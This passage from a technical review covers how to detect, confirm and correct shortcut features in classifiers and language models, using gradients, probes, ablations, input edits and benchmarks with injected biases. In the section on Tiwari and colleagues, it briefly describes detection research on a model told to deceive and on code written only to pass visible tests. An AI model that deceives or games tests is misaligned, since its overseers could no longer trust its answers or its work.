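The slope can be misleading even with perfect data. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but the model uses only the second. A probe on the first unit gives a slope of 1, yet changing that unit alone has no effect. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two units never differ. The gradient for the first unit is zero, which correctly reflects that the model doesn't rely on it.

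When an ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, so the low scores don't mean that probes usually predict the wrong direction. Their probe also uses only the last position in the prompt, while the ablation covers almost every position. In three of the four models, the probe predicted roughly zero and the gradient predicted a larger effect in about a third of the selected cases. Almost all of these cases involved units that were never active at the last position.

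The results are still strong evidence that gradients can predict the effects of ablations, at least for small changes. Gradients were less reliable for larger changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed a unit's direction to five times its maximum observed activation, most gradient predictions were off by more than half their size. They tested only one layer of each model.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to deceive and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder units by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by the gradient of the model's answer. Only 22 units were in the top 200 of both rankings.

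Ablating units near the top of both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number of units removed. Ablating units from the probe's ranking alone changed 6%, and ablating random units changed 1%. Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did matter, but the units that most resembled it were a poor guide to its effect.

The gradient ranking did no better on its own. Ablating its top 16 units changed only 5.4% of answers, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' results. A likely explanation is that Tiwari and colleagues ranked units by the size of the gradient alone, while Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change in activation. Ablating a unit with a gradient of 2 and an activation of 0 removes nothing, yet the gradient alone ranks it above a unit with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4, which has a predicted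 effect of 2. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 units by combining activation with alignment to the probe, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers.

Ablation can mislead too if the units don't capture the representation well. In a side test, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. Ablating 50 units changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original representation. The reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. The test didn't measure the language model's behaviour, but the same problem could affect any shortcut search that uses a sparse autoencoder. It is safer to subtract the unit's contribution from the original activations and run the classifier on the result.

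A developer should also check what else the ablation changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the target feature by the average change in all the other features. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average.

### Which score suits which access

| Access to the model | Suitable measure | What else it needs | Main source of error |
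|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Regression or conditional independence test on the outputs | Labels for the candidate and for features that go with it | A correlated feature that nobody labelled |
| Activations | ICON | A few hundred examples with labelled concepts | A shortcut that closely follows the class label |
| Gradients | Gradient Trail | Class labels and enough mistakes | Relevant evidence that is missing from the mistakes |
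| Gradients and training data | OSCAR | Attribute labels, two more models and aligned images | Different features in the same region |

A developer who sees only the model's outputs loses little by not having ICON. Partial R² measures how much worse a regression fits without a concept. In Rane and colleagues' tests on artificial images, it had an error of 0.14 at the output, compared with 0.15 for ICON. ICON did better in the hidden layers.

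The labels can come from clusters or automatic tags, but labeling errors can shift credit to the wrong feature. In the boat example, suppose the water tags have a correlation of only 0.5 with the actual presence of water. Boats, at 0.6, would then predict the output better than the water tags, and ICON would rank boats first even though the model ignores them.

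## Confirming a candidate by changing the input

The most direct test of reliance is to change the candidate feature in the input and see whether the model's output changes. For example, because boats often appear with water, a developer can edit out the water and keep the boat to test the effect of the water alone. Unlike ablation, this test needs only the model's outputs.

### The edit and its control

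The developer takes examples with known labels and adds, removes or replaces the feature without changing anything that determines the label. Any edit may affect the output a little, for instance because it leaves visible traces. The developer therefore also makes a control edit, which is a change of similar size that leaves the candidate feature as it was:

effect = average change after the targeted edit − average change after the control edit

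Suppose a Waterbirds classifier gives these average probabilities of "waterbird" for 100 waterbirds photographed on water (the numbers are invented):

| Background | Probability of "waterbird" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original water | 0.90 | |
| A different lake | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| A forest | 0.55 | −0.35 |

Pasting in a new background lowers the probability by 0.04 even if the new background also shows water. After subtracting this drop, the effect of replacing water with land is −0.31.

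The control should use the same operation as the targeted edit. Alavi tested candidate edits on image classifiers, using simple pixel changes as controls. The test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. After seeing this result, Alavi used placebo edits as the control instead, and the test confirmed none of the placebo edits.

Measuring the model's confidence is also better than counting changed predictions. When Alavi raised the number of planted cues in the cat and dog images from four to eight, changing one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five training runs, while one based on the logit margin, the difference between the raw scores for the two classes, found all eight cues.

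Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, used a targeted edit and a control to test an apparent success in biology. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether an immune-cell receptor binds to a peptide (a short protein fragment), and included results from five biology tools in the prompts. The model reached an AUC of 0.81 on new peptides, compared with 0.49 for a model trained without the tool results.

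One tool's output included a file name containing the ID of a protein structure, and the first two digits of the ID were enough to predict the label with an AUC of 0.70. When Liu and colleagues replaced every ID with a placeholder, the language model's AUC fell to 0.50. Replacing the peptide sequences in the same way left it at 0.82. The model therefore depended on the IDs and did not need the peptide's sequence, although the task is to predict what binds to the peptide. Liu and colleagues caution that redaction can also lower performance by removing correlated information or making the input unfamiliar. Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation here, because the peptide placeholders did not lower the AUC.

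### Testing text patterns with UNMASK

An ID can be replaced automatically, but removing a pattern from ordinary language usually means rewriting the sentence. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use language models to propose patterns and to rewrite the text. Their main task is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task.

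GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for an example. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never" or "not", and another checks whether the two sentences share most of their words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each pattern's code with its description. Removing faulty code and duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 172.

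The code can then check every pattern on a sample of 5,000 training examples. For each pattern and label, Fisher's exact test calculates a p-value, the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated. With three labels there are 516 tests, so UNMASK guards against chance results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i that satisfies:

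pᵢ ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

Here m is the number of tests. The procedure accepts every result up to that rank. The largest p-value to pass was about 0.004, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have required 0.0001. A pattern must also raise the odds of its label by at least half, and the association must hold again in the 30% of examples that UNMASK keeps for validation. UNMASK then ranks the remaining patterns by the strength of the association, how much of the class they cover and how precisely they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.

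These patterns are associated with the labels, but a model may not use them. To test whether it does, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the relationship between the sentences. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without access to the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. The researchers count a pattern as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

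They confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs:

| Pattern and associated label | Tested | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa | Average change on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (entailment) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −11 to −15 points |
| Negation or absolute words (contradiction) | 6 | 5 | 2 | −7 to −10 points |
| Long hypothesis (neutral) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −11 points |

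The nine confirmed patterns amount to about three shortcuts. When several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together, so part of the change attributed to one pattern may be due to another.

The pattern that failed on both models combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It had one of the strongest associations with contradiction, raising the odds tenfold. A strong association does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but this pattern is a poor example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed. The test had only 27 pairs of examples, and by their own estimate it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

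The difference between the two models is better supported. One pattern pairs a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. On the same 78 rewritten examples, BERT's probability fell by about seven points, while RoBERTa's barely changed.

### Whether confirmed patterns help with retraining

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT alongside a small model that was given only the patterns, so that BERT would learn mainly what the patterns could not explain. They tested it on HANS, a dataset in which word overlap often points to the wrong answer. In the best version, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

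They also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

This is good evidence that the patterns are useful for retraining, but not that they need to be confirmed first. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed when GPT-4o removed them together, and nine passed on BERT when GPT-4o removed them one at a time. Leaving out the tenth raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Alavi got a similar result on HANS with a different method. Training on all 12 kinds of text edit gave 64.7%, compared with 62.4% for a selection based on the model's responses.

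Sentiment classification tests whether UNMASK can reject patterns that are not shortcuts. On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the patterns were mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed, and the average change was below one percentage point. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained on the IMDB patterns anyway, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDB and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets, and rose by about a point on SST-2. They ran this test only once, on BERT.

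The rewritten review must express the same positive opinion in another way, so a model that recognises sentiment should give the same answer. The result therefore does not mean that BERT ignores the word "excellent". For the same reason, removing these words from training would not be expected to help.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Developers use data like this to evaluate reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In one part of the dataset, responses longer than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of rejection. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal was always the preferred response to a prompt about personal information. The search did not include a reward model, so it could not show whether any model uses these patterns. The refusals may not be a shortcut, because refusing to reveal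 personal information can be the correct response.

### An agent that designs its own test images

For images, the edits usually require a generative model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) combines one with an agent built on the language model Claude, which can run code and call image tools. The agent starts with a vision model and an object, such as a teddy bear. It looks at the images that score highest for that object and proposes an attribute that could explain the scores. It then generates new images or edits existing ones, measures the vision model's response, and revises its hypothesis.

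When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of images. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the proposed attribute. If the vision model's average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent examines the images whose scores don't fit its conclusion and starts again. In one case, it had concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Among the new images, bears with a child playing with them scored highest, so the agent changed its hypothesis. The agent can repeat this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

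Li and colleagues ran the agent on 130 models with injected dependencies and also on existing models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The last check is less strict than an edit with a control, because it compares two sets of separately generated images. A picture with a crosswalk may also show the pedestrian from a more typical angle or in better light. To isolate the crosswalk's effect, a developer could paint it out of an existing image and, as a control, paint over a similar patch of plain road.

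### Changing one property of a generated image

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) make narrower changes with a tool called Detect. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal channels. Many of these channels control a recognisable property, such as lighting or eyebrow height. Detect generates an image and uses gradients to find the channels most likely to affect the classifier. It then changes one channel at a time and records any change that lowers the raw score for the class by at least 40%.

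A vision-language model compares the images before and after the edit and checks whether the property relevant to the task has changed. For example, removing glasses should lower the score of a classifier that recognises glasses. If raising the eyebrows also lowers it, Detect reports a spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that were both more than 99% accurate at recognising glasses. In a ResNet-50, 65% of the influential channels were relevant to the task, versus 41% in SWAG, an image model whose pretrained layers they had left unchanged. These percentages are rough because many of SWAG's channels seem to have been counted as both relevant and spurious. The two counts add up to 95, but the analysis covered only 60 channels.

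The overlap may arise partly because a single channel can affect several properties. For example, a channel that removes the glasses may also slightly change the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues count such a channel as relevant and ignore the smaller change, so they could miss a model's reliance on eyebrows.

They also warn against looking for shortcuts in a weak classifier. Its errors often come from underfitting, meaning it has not learned the relevant features well enough, or from confusion between similar classes. Their example is a model that distinguishes 78 breeds of dog with 87.9% accuracy. If such a model can barely choose between two breeds, a small change to the background may change its answer. A control edit might change the answer just as easily, which would suggest the model needs better training in general.

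### How an edit can mislead

An edit may accidentally change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten examples that UNMASK had accepted. The original label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The five failures among the pairs were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. But if 10% of the edits did change the label, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points, as much as many of the effects on BERT. Label changes cannot fully explain BERT's results for the patterns where RoBERTa hardly responded to the same edits, but they weaken the evidence for the other patterns.

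An edit may also leave the feature in place. In one example from Ravuru and Srivastava, GPT-4o removed "neither" and "no one" from a hypothesis but added "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepted the change because "cannot" is not on its list of negations, although the sentence is still negative. Edits like this make the classifier's reliance on the feature look smaller than it is.

Finally, an edit may change too much. Removing the water around a boat can leave the boat on grass, and the model may become less confident simply because the scene is unusual. Ravuru and Srivastava don't use control edits, so BERT may be responding partly to GPT-4o's rewording. The sentiment results are somewhat reassuring, because rewording the reviews barely changed the predictions.

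### Training with incomplete or faulty edits

Edited examples can also serve as training data. If the background changes at random while the label stays the same, the background no longer predicts the label. Alavi analysed what happens when the edits cover only some of the shortcuts, and when the model that checks the edits (the validator) accepts some that change the true label.

The analysis assumes two equally common classes, one relevant feature and several shortcuts, all independent of one another within each class. The classifier is linear, and the edits make every covered shortcut random throughout the training data. With unlimited data, the strength of a feature that agrees with the label at rate p is s = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a group of examples in which some shortcuts conflict with the label, the classifier's margin is:

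margin = s of the relevant feature + sum of s for uncovered shortcuts that agree − sum of s for uncovered shortcuts that conflict

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive. In one of Alavi's examples, the relevant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and shortcuts A, B and C agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their strengths are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41, which gives these margins:

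| Shortcuts covered | Only B conflicts | A, B and C conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | −3.95 |
| A | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| A and B | 1.79 | 0.98 |

Covering A improves the margin of the worst group but makes the classifier wrong when only B conflicts, because A no longer compensates for B. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Covering both A and B is enough to make the classifier correct on every group, because the relevant feature is stronger than C.

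The same model gives the highest share of label-changing edits that the classifier can tolerate:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here p belongs to the relevant feature, R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ converts that strength back into a probability. The limit is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.60, or 33%, with A and B covered, and 50% with all three covered.

Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and that a model checked them, but simulations closely matched the theory, and experiments on real photographs partly supported it. In the photographs, both the background and a watermark usually agreed with the bird type. Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the bird type. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

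The theory was less accurate about faulty edits. With only the background covered, the predicted limit was 10%, but 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. After seeing this result, Alavi adjusted the formula for the unequal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which lowered the predicted limit to 3%. In networks trained from scratch on images of cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as faulty edits increased, with no sharp limit.

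The procedure that Alavi proposes, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), has four steps:

1. Propose several types of edit, apply them to images not used in training, and have a validator reject any that seem to change the label.
2. Keep the types that change the model's logit margin significantly more than control edits do.
3. Check a sample of the accepted edits of each type, and drop the type if too many could be faulty.
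4. Retrain on edited images, then repeat until no new type of edit has more effect than the controls.

On the bird photographs, Alavi included a type of edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. It passed the second step because a good classifier should respond to the bird. In the third step, 50 of these edits were sampled and checked, and all were faulty, so PEEL dropped that type. Without this check, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

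Even if none of the 50 sampled edits is faulty, the true fault rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is above the 3% limit for covering only the background. Showing that the rate is below that limit would take a sample of 99 edits with no faults.

These edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. When a generative model made the edits, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs reached only 78.9%. On CelebA it was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits the validator accepted changed the type of background.

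## Testing the scores on models with injected biases

When TRoVe puts a basketball court at the top of its list for an existing model, a developer can't look up whether that is correct, because nobody has a complete list of what the model has learned. Researchers therefore test discovery methods on models with injected biases, whose shortcuts they know in advance. The usual procedure has six steps:

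1. Choose a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.
2. Add it to most of the training examples in one class and to few of the others.
3. Train a model on these examples.
4. Check that the model has learned to use the feature.
5. Run the discovery method on the model and a validation set, without giving it any information about the feature.
6. Compare the resulting ranking with the known answer.

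### Scoring the ranking

The simplest score is precision at k, the share of the first k images on the list that show the injected feature. If 9 of the first 10 images show it, precision at 10 is 90%. A developer who looked at those images would probably notice the feature.

Precision at k works well when each model has one injected bias. For models with several, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use two other scores. They define a blind spot as a recognisable set of images on which a model does much worse than on the rest. A discovery method returns groups of images, and a group matches a blind spot if at least 80% of its images belong to that blind spot. The method has found a blind spot if the matching groups together contain at least 80% of its images. The scores are:

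- discovery rate = blind spots found / all blind spots
- false discovery rate = returned groups that match no blind spot / all returned groups

In this invented example, the validation set has 100 images with a red background, 100 with a watermark and 50 with blur. The model does badly on all three kinds. A discovery method returns four groups:

| Group | Red background | Watermark | Blur | None of these | Match |
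|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Red background |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Red background |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | None |

The first two groups contain 85 of the 100 images with a red background, so the method has found that blind spot. It has missed the other two blind spots because the third group mixes them together. The discovery rate is 1/3 and the false discovery rate is 2/4. Precision at 10 could still be 100% for the red background.

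### Checking what the model learned

A model may not learn a misleading pattern added to its training data. Plumb and colleagues tried to create blind spots in models trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and in 25 of 90 cases the model failed to learn at least one of them. Without the check in step 4, the test would count it as a failure when a discovery method correctly leaves out a blind spot that doesn't exist.

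Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the check by editing images, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images without the injected feature that a model had assigned to other classes, added the feature, and counted how many moved to the class that the feature accompanied in training:

spurious score = images that move to that class / all images tested

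If adding a hospital tag changes the model's prediction for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class they tested.

The test needs normal models as controls. A discovery method that lists the reddest images first regardless of the model would get a perfect score on every model with an injected bias towards red backgrounds, and only a model that ignores red would expose the problem. The best control is a model trained on images where the feature appears equally often in every class. The feature is then present in the validation images, so a faulty method can flag it.

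If researchers use the check in step 4 to discard every model that barely learned the injected bias, the remaining shortcuts will tend to be strong ones, which are probably easier to find.

### Three earlier test sets

Before 2022, researchers mostly evaluated discovery methods by looking at examples or by testing them on a few slices. To test Domino on a larger scale, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known slice on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower. Most used photographs, but 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

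Only 706 of the settings involve a correlation that could create a shortcut. In the others, the model does badly on a slice because the slice is rare in the training data or has many wrong labels. To create each correlation, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected examples from a larger dataset so that the label and another property had a chosen correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. If half of the examples belong to the class and half have the property, a correlation of 0.2 means the two agree in 60% of examples, and 0.8 means they agree in 90%.

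Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The score counts only the best-matching slice, so it doesn't penalise a method for also returning many irrelevant ones. Results were worse for weaker slices. The best design also depended on the type of slice. With photographs and trained models, the classifier's own embeddings were about 15 points worse than CLIP's overall, but the gap was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a property represents it well. The plain confusion matrix also beat the mixture model on these correlations, so the overall result is a poor guide to how well Domino finds shortcuts.

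Trained models can also have weaknesses that nobody injected, and a method that finds one of these instead of the known slice gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models by generating random predictions with chosen error rates. For photographs, accuracy was 40% within the slice and 75% elsewhere, so there was probably no other slice to find. Scores were often higher on these simulated models than on trained ones.

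Plumb and colleagues avoided the problem by using synthetic images for their test set, SpotCheck. A ResNet-18 has to detect whether an image contains a square. The images also vary in other properties, such as whether they contain a circle and whether the shapes have stripes. A blind spot is a combination of five to seven of these properties, and each of the 100 models has one to three blind spots. The models were almost always wrong inside their blind spots and about 99% accurate outside them, which makes other systematic weaknesses unlikely.

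Plumb and colleagues compared Domino with three other methods. Barlow uses decision trees and an adversarially trained network, Spotlight searches the model's embeddings for regions with high loss, and their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them. They then ran a similar test on COCO photographs:

| Method | Discovery rate on synthetic images | Discovery rate on photographs |
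|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered the matching thresholds from 80% to 50%. Spotlight beat Domino on synthetic images but did much worse than Domino on photographs, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which suits photographs better. A developer who chose between the two using the synthetic images would have picked the wrong one for photographs.

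On the synthetic images, discovery rates fell for all four methods and false discovery rates rose as the number of blind spots increased from one to three. Many failures occurred because the methods merged several blind spots into one group, as in the third row of the invented example. Blind spots defined by more properties were harder to find for every method except Spotlight.

The false discovery rates on synthetic images were only 2% to 9%, partly because of how Plumb and colleagues calculated them. They counted groups from the top of each list only until they reached the discovery rate. In the invented example, they would stop after the second group and report 0% instead of 50%. They also left out models for which a method found nothing.

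SpotCheck can test whether a method groups errors correctly, but not whether it can distinguish errors caused by a shortcut from errors caused by blur. Plumb and colleagues created the blind spots by giving training images the wrong labels, for example by labelling every image that contains both a square and a circle as "no square". The model then makes errors because it learned wrong labels, not because it relies on a cue that usually works.

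RaVL's test set, from 2024, returned to shortcuts. It has 654 vision-language models, all for single images.

### TRoVe's moving circles

For TRoVe, Varma and colleagues generated sequences of 2, 3, 5 or 10 small images in which a blue circle moves north, south, east or west across a black background. The model has to classify the direction. They injected one of three static features: a red background, a red square somewhere in the image, or a red circle instead of a blue one. The feature was common in sequences where the circle moves south and rare in the others, so a model could learn to treat red as evidence of "moving south".

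For each model, they first checked that the task required movement. With no red in the data, a model that received the whole sequence had to be at least 20 percentage points more accurate than one that received a single image. They then checked that the biased model had learned the shortcut. For at least one direction, red had to lower the model's accuracy by more than 20 points, both on single images and on whole sequences.

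After these checks, 101 models remained, of which 42 had a bias towards the red background, 46 towards the red square and 13 towards the red circle. Varma and colleagues ran TRoVe on each model and compared it with five alternatives. Domino, George and Distilling Failures are methods for finding errors in data without a time dimension. Confidence ranks single images by how confident the model is about them, and the last alternative is a random order. These are the results for precision at 25:

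| Method | Red background | Red square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 19.6% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Domino | 47.0% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| George | 44.7% | 41.1% | 46.8% |
| Distilling Failures | 62.0% | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Confidence | 60.6% | 97.0% | 59.4% |
| TRoVe | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

Varma and colleagues report that TRoVe improves on Confidence, the closest alternative, by 28.6%, but they don't say which metric this refers to. The figure best fits precision at 25, on which TRoVe averages about 99% across all 101 models and Confidence about 77%. The improvement is relative, and the absolute difference is about 22 percentage points. Almost all of that difference comes from the red backgrounds and red circles, because Confidence found the red squares nearly as well as TRoVe did.

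The comparison with Domino, George and Distilling Failures is less informative. These methods rank whole sequences, so Varma and colleagues took the images of each sequence in order. If red appears in four of a sequence's ten images, even a method that ranks the right sequence first gets a precision at 10 of 40%. Judging by the shares of red images that Varma and colleagues report, a perfect ranking of sequences would score roughly two-thirds on average. Distilling Failures averaged 61%, so it may have ranked the sequences almost as well as possible. TRoVe seems to beat it mainly by picking out the right images within a sequence. That is useful to a developer, but the lower score doesn't mean that Distilling Failures missed the shortcut.

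TRoVe did well at every sequence length, while Confidence got worse as the sequences became longer. TRoVe also did well whether red appeared in a few images of a sequence or in all of them. Its scores were slightly lower on R-precision, averaging 93.2%. R-precision sets k to the total number of images that show the feature, so a small share of the red images were missing from the top k.

TRoVe makes a separate list for each class, and Varma and colleagues scored only the list for the class they knew the feature affected. They also don't report running TRoVe on the bias-free models, which they used only to check the task. The test therefore provides no estimate of how often TRoVe raises false alarms.

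### What each score contributes

TRoVe adds an error contribution score to a static bias score. Varma and colleagues tested what happens without the error contribution score:

| Ranking | Precision at 10 | Precision at 100 | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 99.1% | 98.9% | 93.2% |
| Static bias score only | 76.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |

Without the error contribution score, TRoVe's precision at 10 is about the same as Confidence's average of 77%. This makes sense because both methods then depend on how confidently the model classifies a single image. The error contribution score seems to account for TRoVe's entire lead in precision at 10.

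Varma and colleagues did not test the error contribution score alone, because it wouldn't specifically target static features that the model has learned to use. So it is unclear how much adding the static bias score improves the ranking.

Their test set may not be enough to answer this. Red is the only feature they added, and it is both a cause of errors and a shortcut, so the error contribution score alone might put the red images first. A better test would also include a feature that causes errors without being a shortcut. For example, Varma and colleagues could blur some images equally often in every direction and check whether the static bias score moves blur below red.

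### Building the bias into the model directly

Li and colleagues, who developed the agent that designs its own test images, built each of their 130 models from two existing ones instead of training models on biased data. The first scores how clearly an image shows an object, such as a bird. The second checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the attribute is missing, the combined model lowers the first model's score by a chosen amount.

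Using a formula to apply the dependency to the finished score makes it possible to build 18 kinds of dependency and adjust their strength without checking whether training worked. But a trained network may mix a dependency with everything else it has learned, so the test set suits an agent that uses only a model's outputs and would be less suitable for a method that examines internal representations.

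To evaluate the agent's conclusion, Li and colleagues generated 10 images that should get high scores if the conclusion is right and 10 that should get low scores. The predictiveness score is the share of these 20 predictions that were correct. It improved as the agent revised its conclusions and was higher than for three alternatives that don't revise theirs. However, the agent uses a very similar test to decide whether to continue, so we would expect revision to improve this score. Li and colleagues also had a language model compare the conclusions with the true dependency, and it chose the agent's conclusions more than half the time.

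Scores were lower when the dependency was weaker. They were also lower when the dependency was unusual, as with an apron detector that gives higher scores when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations may limit the hypotheses the agent considers.

Ten more models each depended on two attributes. In five, the score was high only if both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent found both attributes in four of these models. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent found both in only one model, probably because it stopped after finding the first. With only five models of each kind, these success rates are imprecise, but natural shortcuts may often be of the second kind. For example, a classifier might accept either water or a boat as evidence of a waterbird.

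### When the user doesn't know what to look for

The user of a discovery method usually doesn't know which shortcut a model relies on, so the method must work without that information. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods can help such a user. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The injected features were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

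The first kind of explanation was a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the injected feature, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for bone-age models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models given the same tagged images, even though the normal models did not use the tag. For dog-breed models, the simplest method scored higher on the normal model (0.76) than on the biased one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. All four methods had difficulty with the blurred background.

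The second kind, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, but not their reliance on blur. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medically relevant concepts, they could not distinguish the biased models from the normal ones. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it helped only if the user already knew which images to examine.

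They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half or so of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. For the biased model, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
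| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about possible spurious features and used TCAV tended to reject the model. People shown influential training images gave the normal model a median rating of 3 too, so that rating may reflect doubt about the explanations as much as about the shortcut.

TRoVe might do better because it searches the validation set and gives the user a ranked list. But the user still has to recognise what the images on the list have in common. Varma and colleagues assume that high precision makes this easy, which is reasonable for red squares, but they did not test it with users. Eyuboglu and colleagues came closer to testing this by measuring how often Domino named the known slice correctly. For correlations in photographs, the correct name or a synonym was Domino's first suggestion in 41.0% of settings and among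 the first ten in 55.4%.

### When the validation set has few exceptions

Most of these tests use many examples where the injected feature conflicts with the label. Delzer and Bender (2026) examined a harder case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small training and validation sets, and in both sets the shortcut correlated very strongly with the label, as might happen in medicine. They mainly aimed to compare methods for correcting biased models, most of which require group labels.

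They ran these methods once with the correct group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of many images, which should group together images that the model classifies in the same way. It worked less well when the features were complex or some groups were very small. Clustering can easily merge a handful of exceptions into a larger cluster.

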